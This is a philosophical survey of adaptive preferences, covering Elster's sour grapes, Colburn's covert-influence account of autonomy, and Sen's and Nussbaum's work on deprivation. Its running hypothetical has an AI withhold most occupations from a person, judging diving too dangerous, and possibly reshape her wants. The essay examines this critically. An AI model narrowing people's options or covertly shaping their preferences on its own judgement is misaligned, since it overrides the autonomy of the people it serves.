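# Adaptive preferences and free choice among options selected by someone else

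## Preferences, options and autonomy

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because of which options are, or seem, open to them. People who cannot have a thing often stop wanting it, and people with few choices often come to like the ones they have. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster coined the term in the early 1980s. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made adaptive preferences a central problem in thinking about poverty and the position of women. Adaptive preferences are relevant whenever one party decides what another may choose from, as parents, employers and governments do, and as an AI system might.

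Suppose Mara is choosing an occupation. There are two hundred she could learn and be paid to do. A well-meaning AI that controls the training places shows her five: carpenter, nurse, surveyor, translator and baker. It leaves out the other 195, including deep-sea diving, which it judges too dangerous. It lets her choose freely among the five, and she gladly chooses carpentry. Nobody has threatened her or lied to her, and if a friend asked, she would say she got what she wanted.

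It is hard to say whether anything has gone wrong here, partly because the case leaves open whether Mara knows about the other 195 occupations, and whether she wanted to dive before she saw the list or had never considered it.

### The terms

A person's option set, also called her menu or list, consists of the alternatives she can actually choose from. Mara's option set has five members. The designer is whoever decides what goes into someone else's option set, whether a person, an institution or an AI.

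The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y", which is subjective because it belongs to a particular agent. People can have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as the outcome of a lottery, so Mara can prefer diving to carpentry even when diving is not on offer. Preferences can also be incomplete. Someone who must pick one of five things, and knows which she likes best, doesn't need to rank the other four. Mara's choice therefore shows that she prefers carpentry to the four other trades she was offered, but not how she would rank the 195 she never got to compare.

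Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for her. On one influential view, it consists in getting what she prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists adopted this view because pleasure and pain are hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices can reveal preferences. The view also has moral appeal. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2016) cites the economist John Harsanyi, who held that the ultimate criterion of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. Few philosophers now think that satisfying just any preference makes a life go better, and many restrict the view to the preferences a well-informed person would have. Most surveys of whether people are satisfied still rely on the simple version.

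Autonomy is, most simply, governing oneself. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, describes it as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. The decision need not be deliberate. Colburn imagines a gifted geneticist and pianist who pursues a cure for cancer without ever weighing medicine against music, but who knew what else she could have done and could have explained her course if asked. Some accounts of autonomy add conditions. Joseph Raz, for example, requires that a person have enough options of enough different kinds. Many writers distinguish autonomy, which concerns whether a person's desires are her own, from freedom, which concerns whether anything stops her from acting on them.

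### A bad list and altered wants

One worry about Mara is that her list is bad because it is too short, lacks the kinds of work that matter, or rests on reasons that the designer had no right to act on. Another is that the list has changed what she wants, so that she is glad of carpentry because it was on the list. Let *R* be Mara's ranking of all two hundred occupations and *O* the set of five that she can choose from. The first worry is about *O*, with *R* taken as given. The second is that *R* may depend on *O*, so that she would have ranked the two hundred differently if the AI had shown her a different five.

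In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, the philosopher David Enoch (2020) distinguishes adapting a preference from choosing the best option left. He describes a teenager with some talent for both music and philosophy. She ranks composer first, philosopher second and lawyer third, then finds out that she will never be a good enough composer, and goes into philosophy. This choice alone does not make her preference adaptive, because she preferred philosophy to law before the news and still does. Her preference has adapted only if she now ranks philosophy above music as well, so that she would choose it even if she could have been a great composer.

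The same distinction applies to Mara's case. Suppose she has wanted to dive since she was ten and takes carpentry as the best of the five occupations on her list. The list may be bad, but she still wants to dive. Now suppose the AI offers her 199 occupations and withholds only diving, which a heart defect would make fatal for her, and within a month she believes diving was always a dull trade. Few people would fault this second list, even though it changed what she wants.

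In this last variant, the way she reached her belief is suspicious, because nothing she learned about her heart bears on whether diving is dull. If she had simply concluded that diving was not worth dying for, that would be ordinary learning. Enoch makes the same allowance for the teenager in his example. If the teenager finds out that composing would mean losing most of her friendships, she can sensibly give it up, and her preference has not adapted in any interesting sense. Clear cases of adaptation are therefore rarer than the literature suggests, since an option that is out of reach has very often also come to require greater sacrifices.

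The remedy depends on which worry applies. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill strongly condemned Mormon polygamy but held that the state should leave it alone, since the women entered it voluntarily. Enoch thinks Mill stopped too early, and asks what a woman who becomes a third wife prefers that marriage to. If she prefers it only to staying unmarried in the same community, the problem is her options, and a state that took away the best of them and left the rest unchanged would wrong her further. If she would prefer it even to life in a more equal society that was really open to her, it is more plausible that her preferences have adapted.

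### Why asking people is a poor test

The obvious way to check a list of options is to ask the people who choose from it whether they are content. This is easy to do, treats them as the judges of their own lives, and follows directly from the view that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. It works fairly well as long as their wants have not adapted to the list. If Mara still longs to dive, for example, she will complain.

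Asking people whether they are content with their options fails as a test of those options when the list has altered what they want. In the extreme case, Mara would have come to like any five occupations she was shown. Five occupations can be drawn from two hundred in about two and a half billion ways, and she would have been content with every one of those lists. Because her answer would be the same for every list, it gives no information about any of them.

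*Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) raises a problem for utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how far they satisfy people's wants. If the fox in the fable thinks the grapes he cannot reach are sour, then by this standard keeping him from them does not reduce his welfare. But he thinks they are sour because he was convinced he would never get them, so it is hard to justify keeping him from them by appealing to what he wants.

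People can satisfy their desires by changing the world to fit them or by changing the desires to fit the world. In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester (2024) imagines an extreme case of the second, a machine that uses minor neurosurgery to make people want everything that actually happens. Nothing frustrates them any more, and they sink into lethargy because they have no reason to change anything. On the simple preference view they could hardly be better off, but Forrester takes it as clear that they are badly off.

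Forrester's discussion of how to evaluate a change of desire suggests that asking Mara before she sees the list would also cause problems for the test. If we judge a change by the desires a person had before it, almost every change counts as a loss, even a child's losing the wish to be an astronaut. If we judge it by the desires she has afterwards, the easier a desire is to satisfy, the better it ranks, and desires that reality already satisfies rank highest, which leads back to the machine. Forrester's solution is to give a satisfied desire more weight the more desirable its object is. That may well be right, but it requires a standard other than what the person wants, and asking her was attractive because it needed no such standard.

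It helps somewhat to ask Mara what she would pick if diving were on the list, instead of whether she is content. Enoch cites research, reported by the philosopher Peter Railton, on patients with a permanent colostomy (a surgical opening in the abdomen for waste). Their subjective well-being was higher than they had expected, and higher than that of patients whose colostomy was temporary, yet they would still have preferred to live without one. Because only their contentment had adjusted, a survey of contentment alone would have missed what they wanted. But if Mara's ranking of the options has changed, she will still answer "carpentry." Enoch also warns that it is very hard to establish which description fits a real person, and that the inquiry needed to find out may itself be morally unacceptable.

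Complaints from the people who choose from a list are therefore fairly good evidence against the list, while their contentment is weak evidence in its favour.

### Voluntary, autonomous, well off

Even if we knew all the facts about Mara, we would still have to decide separately whether her choice was voluntary, whether she is autonomous, and whether she is well off.

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti, as quoted by Bornschein, defines a choice as non-voluntary if and only if the chooser makes it because she believes that her alternatives are unacceptable. The standard of acceptability is meant to be objective, so a man who will drink only champagne still drinks it voluntarily. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells Olsaretti's two illustrations. Daisy wants to leave her city in the middle of a desert. Nobody prevents her, so she is free to go, but she stays non-voluntarily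 because she would die on the way. Wendy lives happily in a city with an impenetrable fence around it. She is not free to go, but she stays voluntarily, because the lack of an acceptable alternative is not her reason for staying.

By this definition Mara's choice is voluntary, since she took carpentry because she liked it. It would have been voluntary even if carpentry had been the only trade on the list, provided she liked it for itself, as Wendy likes her city. So a designer can offer a very poor list without making the choice non-voluntary. Misinformation alone, however, can do so. Colburn's bank manager Hilda opens the safe for a robber whose gun, unknown to her, is empty. She has an acceptable alternative but does not believe she does, so she acts non-voluntarily. If the AI had convinced Mara that the other four trades would ruin her health, her choice of carpentry could have been non-voluntary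 in the same way, even if those trades were harmless.

Autonomy also concerns whether Mara decides for herself what is worth doing. Enoch distinguishes two values within autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word on a matter, and non-alienation is having one's own deep commitments determine how the matter goes. Mara has the last word on which of the five trades she enters but no say in which five they are, and Enoch allows that people can lack sovereignty over the options available to them. Whether she has non-alienation depends on whether carpentry fits her deep commitments and, if the list has altered those commitments, on whether they still count as hers.

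Suppose Mara had asked the AI to cut the list down and had agreed beforehand to abide by the result. Philosophers disagree about whether she would be autonomous. Some hold that a person is not autonomous if someone else's authority severely limits her choices, even if she freely accepted those limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the objection that this view reserves the term "autonomous" for ways of life that the theorist finds acceptable.

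Mara could be well off without being autonomous. The AI may be right about diving, and she may live decades longer if she never dives. She could also choose voluntarily and end up worse off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an orphan raised from his earliest years to be a monk can stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of the other two lives, so he stays, though one of them might have been better for him.

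The three questions are connected, which is probably why people confuse them. Enoch holds that autonomy makes a life better, other things being equal, so some of Mara's welfare may depend on her autonomy. Colburn suggests, without argument, that people who cannot make voluntary choices cannot live autonomously. But neither connection means that answering one question answers the others.

An answer about Mara's welfare would not settle what the AI may do either. A theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, because someone can hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still think that no one may impose it on them. It may be true both that diving would have been bad for Mara and that the AI should have left it on the list.

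## Elster's account of sour grapes

Elster published his argument about the fox and the grapes in 1982 as an essay, *Sour grapes*, and then, with slight changes, as a chapter of his 1983 book of the same title. He meant it as an objection to every variety of utilitarianism.

Richard Holton, a philosopher who wrote the preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour grapes*, finds two complaints about utilitarianism here. If people's wants adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, and a utilitarian would have no reason to prefer one policy to another. And when utilitarianism does give an answer, it can be wrong, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he consoles himself without them.

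### How the wants change

Wanting many things one cannot have is hard to live with. Elster thinks this tension sets off a process that the person neither starts nor notices. It works like a drive, "behind my back", as he writes in *Sour grapes*, and he likens it to what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance. The person typically comes to think less of whatever she cannot have, and she tends to give up more than she needs to. For example, if the designer has excluded her from diving, she might lose interest in all physical work, including the carpentry that is still open to her.

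Adaptive preference formation changes how much a person values something, while her beliefs about it may stay the same. Elster imagines a man who misses a promotion. If he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, he has misread the situation, but if he decides that the top job is not worth having, his preference has adapted. Holton points out that this makes the fable a slightly inaccurate illustration. A fox who calls ripe grapes sour is wrong about the grapes, but he could have stopped wanting them without making any mistake. How often people do this is a question for experiments.

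### Telling adaptation from its neighbours

Character planning is deliberate. A man who misses a promotion may see that he is frustrated, understand why, and build a life around the leisure that his lesser job leaves him. He then acts on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. Elster's models are the Stoics and the Buddhists. He associates adaptation with finding fault in what one can't have, and planning with cultivating the good in what one has, so the two often have different results. A man in a less than perfect marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he can cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. Elster thinks planning leaves people happier, since it makes more of what they have, and that it need not reduce their autonomy. But he did not think it always works, and in the preface to his book *Sour grapes* he corrects what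 he calls his earlier "overly enthusiastic" view of how far people can choose their characters.

In precommitment, the preference comes first and the person restricts her own options because of it. Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast because he already wants to get past the sirens. Similarly, some couples marry to stop themselves from leaving on a whim. Elster adds that the restriction can later sustain the preference. A couple may go on preferring each other only because leaving has become hard, and some people refuse to marry to be sure this has not happened.

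Learning is harder to separate from adaptation. A farm labourer who was reluctant to move to the city may come to prefer it after moving, either because he has found out what city life is like or because he has resigned himself to it. Elster's test is to send him back to the farm. If his old preference returns, his preferences were changing with his situation, and if he still prefers the city, he probably learned something. Elster admits that the test is imperfect, because addiction can also be irreversible and further learning can undo what someone learned before. He would give more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both lives. But he doubts that society should bring children up in town and country in alternate years to give them that experience, because they would have less character, even though their choices would be better informed.

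Some people want whatever they do not have. Elster calls such preferences counter-adaptive, and his example is a person who would rather live in London when in Paris and in Paris when in London. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, objects that this person can leave either city at any time, so the person's situation changes but the option set does not. Grass that looks greener on the other side of a fence is a better example, because the fence limits the options. The objection also matters for Mara, who may have grown fond of carpentry because she has become a carpenter. If so, she might have grown just as fond of it with all two hundred occupations open to her.

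### Why resignation that suits rulers need not be their work

The last phenomenon that resembles sour grapes is manipulation. The political theorist Steven Lukes, whom Elster quotes, suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to get people to have the desires one wants them to have. But if the poor want only what little they can get, and this is convenient for the rich, it doesn't follow that the rich brought it about.

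Elster thinks this conclusion rests on two mistakes. Following the historian Paul Veyne's study of authority in the ancient world, he argues that rulers can inspire useful beliefs and values in their subjects only when they are not trying to. He compares the attempt to willing oneself to be spontaneous. The other mistake is to explain people's resignation by its benefit to the rulers. People resign themselves because they would find constant frustration unbearable, and the benefit to the rulers is a side effect. Elster adds that people who invent an ideology to justify their oppression have not thereby invented the oppression.

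The point about benefits seems right to me in the sense that matters for any designer, which is that we can't infer who caused a preference from who benefits from it.

Elster's stronger claim, that rulers cannot shape wants on purpose, is more doubtful. He himself condemns the deliberate manipulation of wants as an attack on autonomy, and there would be little point in condemning it if it were impossible. Either way, an AI that withholds diving may change what Mara wants without intending to, so its lack of intent does not show that it had no influence.

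### Freedom and autonomous wants

Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, measured freedom largely by the number and importance of the things a person can do, whether or not she wants to do them. He rejected the natural view that people are free when they can do what they want, because it implies that one could make people freer by conditioning them to want less.

Elster replies in *Sour grapes* that Berlin's objection holds in cases of conditioning and sour grapes, but not when someone has deliberately trained herself to want only what she can get. He defines being free as being free to do everything that one autonomously wants to do. He admits that he cannot define an autonomous want, but he offers a way to rule out one kind of non-autonomous want. If I want to do something, and know that I am free to do it and free not to do it, then necessity has not shaped my want.

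This test can miss adaptation when the list has more than one item. Mara is free to take up carpentry and free to turn it down for nursing, so her wish to be a carpenter passes. But she may have lost interest in diving because it wasn't on the list, and her freedom to turn down carpentry doesn't rule that out. Elster's other evidence is more useful here. The fewer options a person has, the more likely they are to have shaped her wants. One may also suspect adaptation if her favourite among all conceivable options happens to be on her list, but there is less reason to suspect it if she still wants things that are out of reach.

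Elster also tentatively proposes a formal condition. If a person strictly prefers *x* to *y* when she faces one option set, she should not strictly prefer *y* to *x* when she faces another. A preference may turn into indifference, or indifference into a preference. When the fox gives up on the grapes, for example, he should not also reverse his preference for raspberries over strawberries. Elster's bleakest case is someone who, before entering a concentration camp, would rather be a free civilian than a prisoner and a prisoner than a guard, but who comes to rank guard first, civilian second and prisoner last once inside.

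By this condition, Mara's preferences are suspect if she ranked diving above carpentry when both were open and now ranks carpentry above diving, but not if she has become indifferent between the two. The condition works only if the option set is the only thing that has changed, since ordinary learning can also reverse a ranking.

### The Industrial Revolution

In his main argument against utilitarianism, Elster asks whether industrialisation in Britain between 1750 and 1850 was a good thing if it raised people's wants faster than their means of satisfying them. The numbers below are invented, but they fit his assumptions about total satisfaction.

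| | Life before industry | Early industrial life | Industrial life with wider benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the wants people had before | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| By the wants people had after | 3 | 7 | 12 |

An ordinal utilitarian, who uses only rankings, cannot reach a verdict, because life before industry ranks best by the old wants and worst by the new ones. A cardinal utilitarian, who adds up amounts of satisfaction, compares the 10 that people had with the 7 that they got, and concludes that Britain should not have industrialised.

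Elster finds this unacceptable. The people in the second row want more than they have, which is evidence that their wants no longer merely follow their circumstances. He argues that the smallest loss of welfare cannot always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy, and that nobody would want to solve social problems with vast doses of tranquillisers. He does not claim that frustration is good in itself, or that people should pursue material goods without end, which he says becomes an addiction at some point.

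Mongin raises two difficulties. First, the first row requires villagers to evaluate an industrial society that nobody had yet seen, whereas the utilitarian needs only the 10 and the 7. Second, Elster's own criteria of autonomy conflict. People's wants look autonomous because they now want more than they can have, but they fail the condition against reversals because they have reversed their ranking of village and factory life.

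The second difficulty is more serious. Elster needs autonomy to outweigh satisfaction, so he must be able to identify autonomy, at least in his leading case.

### Colburn's objections

Colburn agrees that adaptation damages autonomy but thinks Elster never explained why. After rejecting several definitions, Elster settles in his book for treating autonomy as a "mere residual", whatever is left once we set aside the desires that irrational mechanisms produced. But we need to know what makes a mechanism bad before we set its products aside. If it is bad because it damages autonomy, and autonomy is what is left once we set aside the products of bad mechanisms, the explanation is circular.

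Elster's contrast between adaptation and character planning has a similar gap. Either process might lead Mara to stop wanting to dive, and in both cases she would stop because diving is unavailable to her. Colburn finds three ways of distinguishing the two in Elster's text and rejects all of them.

Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process, but planning has causes too. He also says that adaptation is unconscious, but so are most changes in what people want. Hardly anyone makes herself hungry on purpose, for example, and only a very strict idea of autonomy would cast doubt on the ordinary wish for food or sleep.

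Elster's remaining proposal is that drives shape adaptive preferences, while second-order preferences shape planned ones. This resembles hierarchical theories, which began with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of desires about desires. Gerald Dworkin, who developed the idea, defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. On this view, adaptation is bad when it leaves a person with wants she would reject if she thought about them.

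Colburn reports an objection from Marilyn Friedman, who describes a woman raised to want to obey her husband. The woman strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also strongly wants not to have such disobedient wants. By Dworkin's definition the wish to obey should take priority, yet she seems more autonomous if she leaves the dishes and questions that wish. Colburn adds that she may wish to be obedient only because her society offers so little to independent women. Her higher-order preference would then be adaptive, but a hierarchical theory would have to count its effect on her other wants as character planning. Defenders can amend the theory to deal with each such case, but he thinks they must still explain why higher-order preferences should have any authority.

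### Covert influence

Colburn's repair is to say what it takes to decide for oneself what is valuable. He holds that a person does so to the extent that she meets two conditions. The endorsement condition is that if she reflected on what to pursue in life, she would judge some things valuable. The independence condition is that her reflection is, or would be, free from factors that limit how far she is deciding for herself. Parents, teachers and friends influence everyone, so independence cannot mean freedom from all influence, and Colburn has to say which influences undermine it.

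His answer is covert influence. An influence on someone's commitments is covert if it is hidden from her and would stop explaining those commitments if she knew about it. He uses an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and at the interval people in the audience want ice cream. They think they want it because ice cream is good. If the manager tells them what he did, some may still want it, but the explanation has to change. They either find their own reasons for wanting it or disown the desire and experience it as an unwelcome craving.

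The fox is in the same position, since he could not keep thinking the grapes sour if he knew his only reason was that he could not reach them. Hunger is different, because learning how it arises neither removes it nor changes its explanation. A person who plans her character also differs from the fox, because she knows what she is doing. On Colburn's view, even if she asked an expert to change her wants by covert techniques, her decision to use them would not be covert.

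Colburn's appeal to covert influence draws the line better than any of Elster's three attempts. It also explains why adaptation is bad, if one accepts Colburn's conception of autonomy, which he admits he has defended only indirectly. He treats the absence of covert influence as necessary for independence and leaves open whether it is sufficient.

### A defence of adapted preferences

Many preferences that depend on a person's options are not covert. A woman who grew up in a fishing village may love fish because there was little else to eat. She knows this and enjoys fish no less for it.

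Cases like hers make it hard to believe that adaptation is always a defect. Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, argues against Elster that people can adjust their desires to what is possible and still be autonomous and rational. Elster had already allowed this for people who adjust deliberately. A bolder defence also covers adjustments that nobody planned. People normally have some reason to pursue what they prefer, without first checking where the preference came from, and past choices and circumstances have shaped nearly everyone's tastes. We should therefore presume that an adapted preference is rational unless the person's own appraisal defeats that presumption. She may act on the preference if she stands by it after thinking it over, but she has a reason not to if she would disown it.

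This gives the right result for the woman who loves fish, and probably for the fox, who would be embarrassed to learn why he thinks the grapes sour. But it is hard to say how much reflection the appraisal requires. A little is not enough, since people can reflect and still endorse circular preferences, but requiring full information about every alternative would ask for more than anyone could have. The appraisal may also have adapted along with the preference. If Mara has come to believe that diving was always a dull trade, she will still endorse her preference after thinking it over, and Friedman's obedient wife may do the same.

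The defender can answer that a proper appraisal must consider how the preference arose. That reply seems right, and it brings the defence close to Colburn's position. Suppose a friend convinces Mara that she lost interest in diving only because it was unavailable to her, and Mara says she is glad she lost interest, because carpentry suits her. The defender accepts her preference. Colburn can then accept it too, since it now rests on reasons she can give, but he would still say that she lacked independence before the conversation. The two positions differ mainly over people who never have that conversation.

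A worry remains about people who aim very low so that they will never be disappointed. Someone might know exactly why she does this, endorse it on reflection, and still waste her life. Anyone who objects has to appeal to something other than her own judgement of what is worth wanting.

### Mara, with and without the full list

Suppose Mara knows that the AI left out 195 occupations and that diving was one of them. If she still wants to dive and takes carpentry as the best trade left, her preferences have not been covertly influenced, even if the list itself is objectionable. The same is true if she decides to give up diving and teaches herself to enjoy woodwork. But if she has come to think diving dull, and her only reason is that she cannot do it, the influence is covert. Knowing about the restriction does not protect her, because she does not see its effect on her. The fox also knew that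 he could not reach the grapes, and on Elster's account this knowledge creates the tension.

Now suppose she believes that the five trades are the only ones. She has no frustrated wish to dive, so Elster's drive does not operate. Her liking for carpentry is still adaptive in the broad sense, because a different five would have given her a different favourite. In this respect she resembles people who have never known any other life, whose cases most concerned Sen and Nussbaum.

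Whether the influence on her is covert depends on which of her judgements we examine. Suppose she prefers carpentry to nursing because she enjoys working with her hands. That would still explain her preference if she learned about the other 195 occupations. The AI hid something from her, but her preference did not depend on its staying hidden. If she also thinks that carpentry is the best work there is, that judgement depends on a false belief and would lose that support if she learned the belief was false. If we called this covert influence as well, every ordinary mistake would count, such as that of a man who carries an umbrella because he wrongly thinks it is raining, and we could no longer use the concept to identify what is special about hypnosis and hidden advertisements.

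On the narrower reading, Mara can fail Colburn's test if she knows what she is missing, but she passes it if the AI keeps her from finding out. Colburn does not claim that the test covers everything that can go wrong with her autonomy, though the result would be odd if it were meant to. His endorsement condition may explain part of what the test leaves out. His geneticist could endorse her career without deliberating partly because she knew what else she could have done. Mara can endorse carpentry over the four other trades on her list in the same way, but she cannot endorse it over diving if she has never heard of diving.

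## Adaptation to deprivation in Sen and Nussbaum

Elster's fox wanted the grapes before he gave them up, whereas Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who may never have hoped for much, because they have been poor, overworked or badly treated for as long as they can remember. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) writes that such people may not complain because they are used to inequality, are unaware that society could change, have lost hope, or accept the established order as legitimate. A person in this position has good reason to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems feasible, since she would otherwise face repeated disappointment.

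Unlike Elster, who asked whether a want was autonomous, Sen asked how well a person was doing, and he found her satisfaction a poor guide. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns quotes his best-known statement of this in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, that someone undernourished, unsheltered and ill "can still be high up in the scale of happiness" after learning to have realistic desires. Sen faults utilitarians rather than the deprived person, because they measure her welfare by her happiness or her fulfilled desires and so overlook her hunger.

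The young people in *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009) had rejected higher education, and their choices illustrate a related difference between Elster's account of adaptation and that of Sen and Nussbaum. Elster describes people who talk themselves out of something they wanted, while Sen and Nussbaum worry more about self-abnegation, in which people put their own interests aside or lose sight of them.

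A person can put others first so completely that she has no view of her own welfare to report. According to Sen, observers have often said that a typical rural Indian woman would not understand a question about her personal welfare, or would answer it by describing how her family was doing. Some writers concluded that the idea of personal welfare does not apply in such societies. Sen replies that these perceptions vary within a society, and that politics and paid work outside the home can change them quickly. He adds that a woman who thinks only of her family's welfare helps to sustain a division of food and medical care that disadvantages her. Acute inequalities often survive, he writes, "by making allies out of the deprived." This claim about how inequality lasts is compatible with Elster's warning that we cannot infer who caused people's resignation from who benefits from it.

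Sen also separates well-being from agency, a person's pursuit of whatever goals she has. A mother who eats last so that her children can eat may achieve her goal and still be underfed.

### Widows and widowers near Calcutta

Sen's best-known evidence comes from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, when the All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed the area around Singur, near Calcutta. Investigators asked widows and widowers about their own health. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, and Sen used some of them in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). The first two rows below give the percentages Sen reports, and the last row gives the difference between them.

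| Own description of health | Widowers | Widows |
|---|---|---|
| "Ill" or "indifferent" | 48.5% | 2.5% |
| "Indifferent" | 45.6% | 0% |
| "Ill" | 2.9% | 2.5% |

Nearly half the widowers complained about their health, but hardly any widows did. About the same share of each group said they were ill, so almost the whole gap came from reports of "indifferent" health, which depend more on what a person thinks she can expect. Sen believes the widows had at least as much to complain about but had come to regard poor health as normal.

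The survey is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Sen's reading requires that the widows were no healthier than the widowers, which their answers cannot establish. Hossain (2024) writes in *Widowhood and its Associated Vulnerabilities in India* that widowed people of both sexes who live alone face food insecurity and abuse, and that the women are more vulnerable. This supports Sen's assumption in general, but Hossain's work was published eighty years after the survey. The groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to adaptation. Widowers could remarry much more easily than widows, so the men who remained widowers may have been older or sicker than other men. The rate of exactly zero is also odd, and may partly reflect how the investigators questioned women or recorded their answers.

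Even if the widows were as unwell as Sen thought, we do not know whether they believed they were well or only told the investigators so. A widow who hid her symptoms out of shame had not adapted, and one who thought her health was good had a mistaken belief rather than a changed preference. So the survey mainly supports the claim that people's reports of how they are can be wrong, and it is weaker evidence about what they want.

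Death rates are a better check of people's health because they do not depend on what people report. In *Health: perception versus observation* (2002), Sen compares Indian states. People in Kerala live longest and report the most illness, while people in Bihar live much shorter lives and report the least. This is probably because people with more schooling and better access to doctors recognise more of their illnesses.

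Sen's 1987 paper makes a starker comparison, using sex ratios. Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while the less developed countries together had 97, although women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and care. If India had had Africa's ratio, it would have had about 30 million more women. The ratios are evidence that many women fared badly, but not that they were content, so they support Sen's argument only together with evidence about what women said or felt.

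It is unclear how common adaptation is. In a 2009 review cited by Robeyns, the development researcher David Clark concluded that the available evidence gave the argument only limited support and was hard to interpret.

### Capability

Sen instead looks at what people are able to do and be. He uses the word "functionings" for the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished, reading, taking part in the life of the community and appearing in public without shame. A person's capability is her real opportunity to achieve functionings. A person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but the one who fasts could have eaten, so their capabilities differ.

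Sen's notation, slightly simplified, shows how this is meant to avoid the problem. Suppose a person has goods *x*. Let *c*(*x*) be the useful properties of those goods, such as the calories in a sack of rice, and let *f* be the way she uses them, which depends on her body and circumstances. Then *b* = *f*(*c*(*x*)) is what she manages to do and be, and *u* = *h*(*b*) is how happy she is with it. Her capability *Q* is the set of every *b* she could achieve with the goods and ways of using them available to her.

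If a hungry widow learns to expect less, *h* changes and *u* goes up. Her food has not changed, so *b* and *Q* stay the same. Her life has therefore improved when assessed by *u* but not by *Q*.

A person's capability is therefore an option set made up of whole ways of living. Mara's capability includes her five trades, along with what she can eat, where she can go and whom she can marry.

Robeyns identifies two places where adaptation can still cause trouble. One is the decision about which functionings matter. If a community decides this for itself, people who have always had low aspirations may leave out things they wrongly think they could never have.

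The other difficulty is that a person may not take an opportunity because she believes it isn't really open to her, or isn't for people like her. Capability measures are meant to respect what people choose to do with their opportunities, so an assessor will treat her decision as a free choice. Tania Burchardt, a social policy researcher, found signs of this in data on people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who had the capability to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who stayed. She concluded that when choices depend so systematically on earlier disadvantage, they are evidence of injustice.

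Sen replies that capability should track what people have reason to value, which may differ from what they happen to value. It also matters whether people have adapted their goals or the means to them. A school-leaver who still wants to be an engineer, but has settled on an apprenticeship because university seems out of reach, has adapted the means. If she no longer wants to be an engineer, she has adapted the goal. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* argues that capability assessments need to distinguish these cases.

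Someone must still say what people have reason to value. Sen preferred to leave that to public discussion and declined to draw up a fixed list, while Nussbaum drew one up.

### Nussbaum's women and her list

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) discusses women she met in India. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for most of her working life. Only the men there could move on to better-paid work, and she seems to have regarded this as how things were. Vasanti, who lived in Gujarat, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. In a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they had neither thought of themselves as malnourished nor protested.

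The women Nussbaum describes lacked different things. Vasanti never came to like being hit, so adaptation had not changed what she wanted, but she came to think that her husband had no right to hit her only after she left him. The women in Andhra Pradesh lacked information about their health. Jayamma comes closest to someone whose wants had shrunk, though Nussbaum's description also fits someone who saw no point in being angry.

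"Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options", a chapter of Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000), opens with a passage from a story by Rabindranath Tagore. A wife recalls a doctor who was upset by the filth in the women's quarters of her house and assumed that it caused the women constant pain. She says he was wrong about the pain: "To those with low self-regard, neglect does not seem unjust."

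Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, would classify this as resignation. He describes "learned worthlessness", in which people still have desires but have come to think that their desires give nobody a reason to act. He distinguishes it from the wise adjustment that the Stoics and Epicureans recommended, in which a person drops a desire because she will be happier without it. If Breakey is right, some of what Sen and Nussbaum call adaptation leaves people's desires intact but damages their sense that they count.

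Nussbaum mainly criticizes Elster's account for starting from a desire the person once had and gave up. Jayamma had probably never wanted the men's work. A girl who learns from infancy that women eat last has no earlier wish to renounce, so she never goes through the frustration that drives Elster's process. His definition therefore leaves out the people whose circumstances have shaped their wants most thoroughly.

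Adaptation can also be harmless. Children sometimes wish they could fly, and Nussbaum notes that we are better off for having given up the wish. Lifelong habit can also do damage even when there was no earlier desire to give up. She therefore concludes that we cannot sort good preferences from bad by looking only at how they arose. We also need to know what people are missing.

Her standard is a list of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She holds that every government should bring all its citizens up to a threshold level of each. As Robeyns summarises her view, people have adaptive preferences when they do not want the items on the list because injustice, oppression,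 ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed their preferences. By this standard, Vasanti lacked bodily integrity during her marriage, and Jayamma lacked control over her material environment, which includes being able to seek work on equal terms with others.

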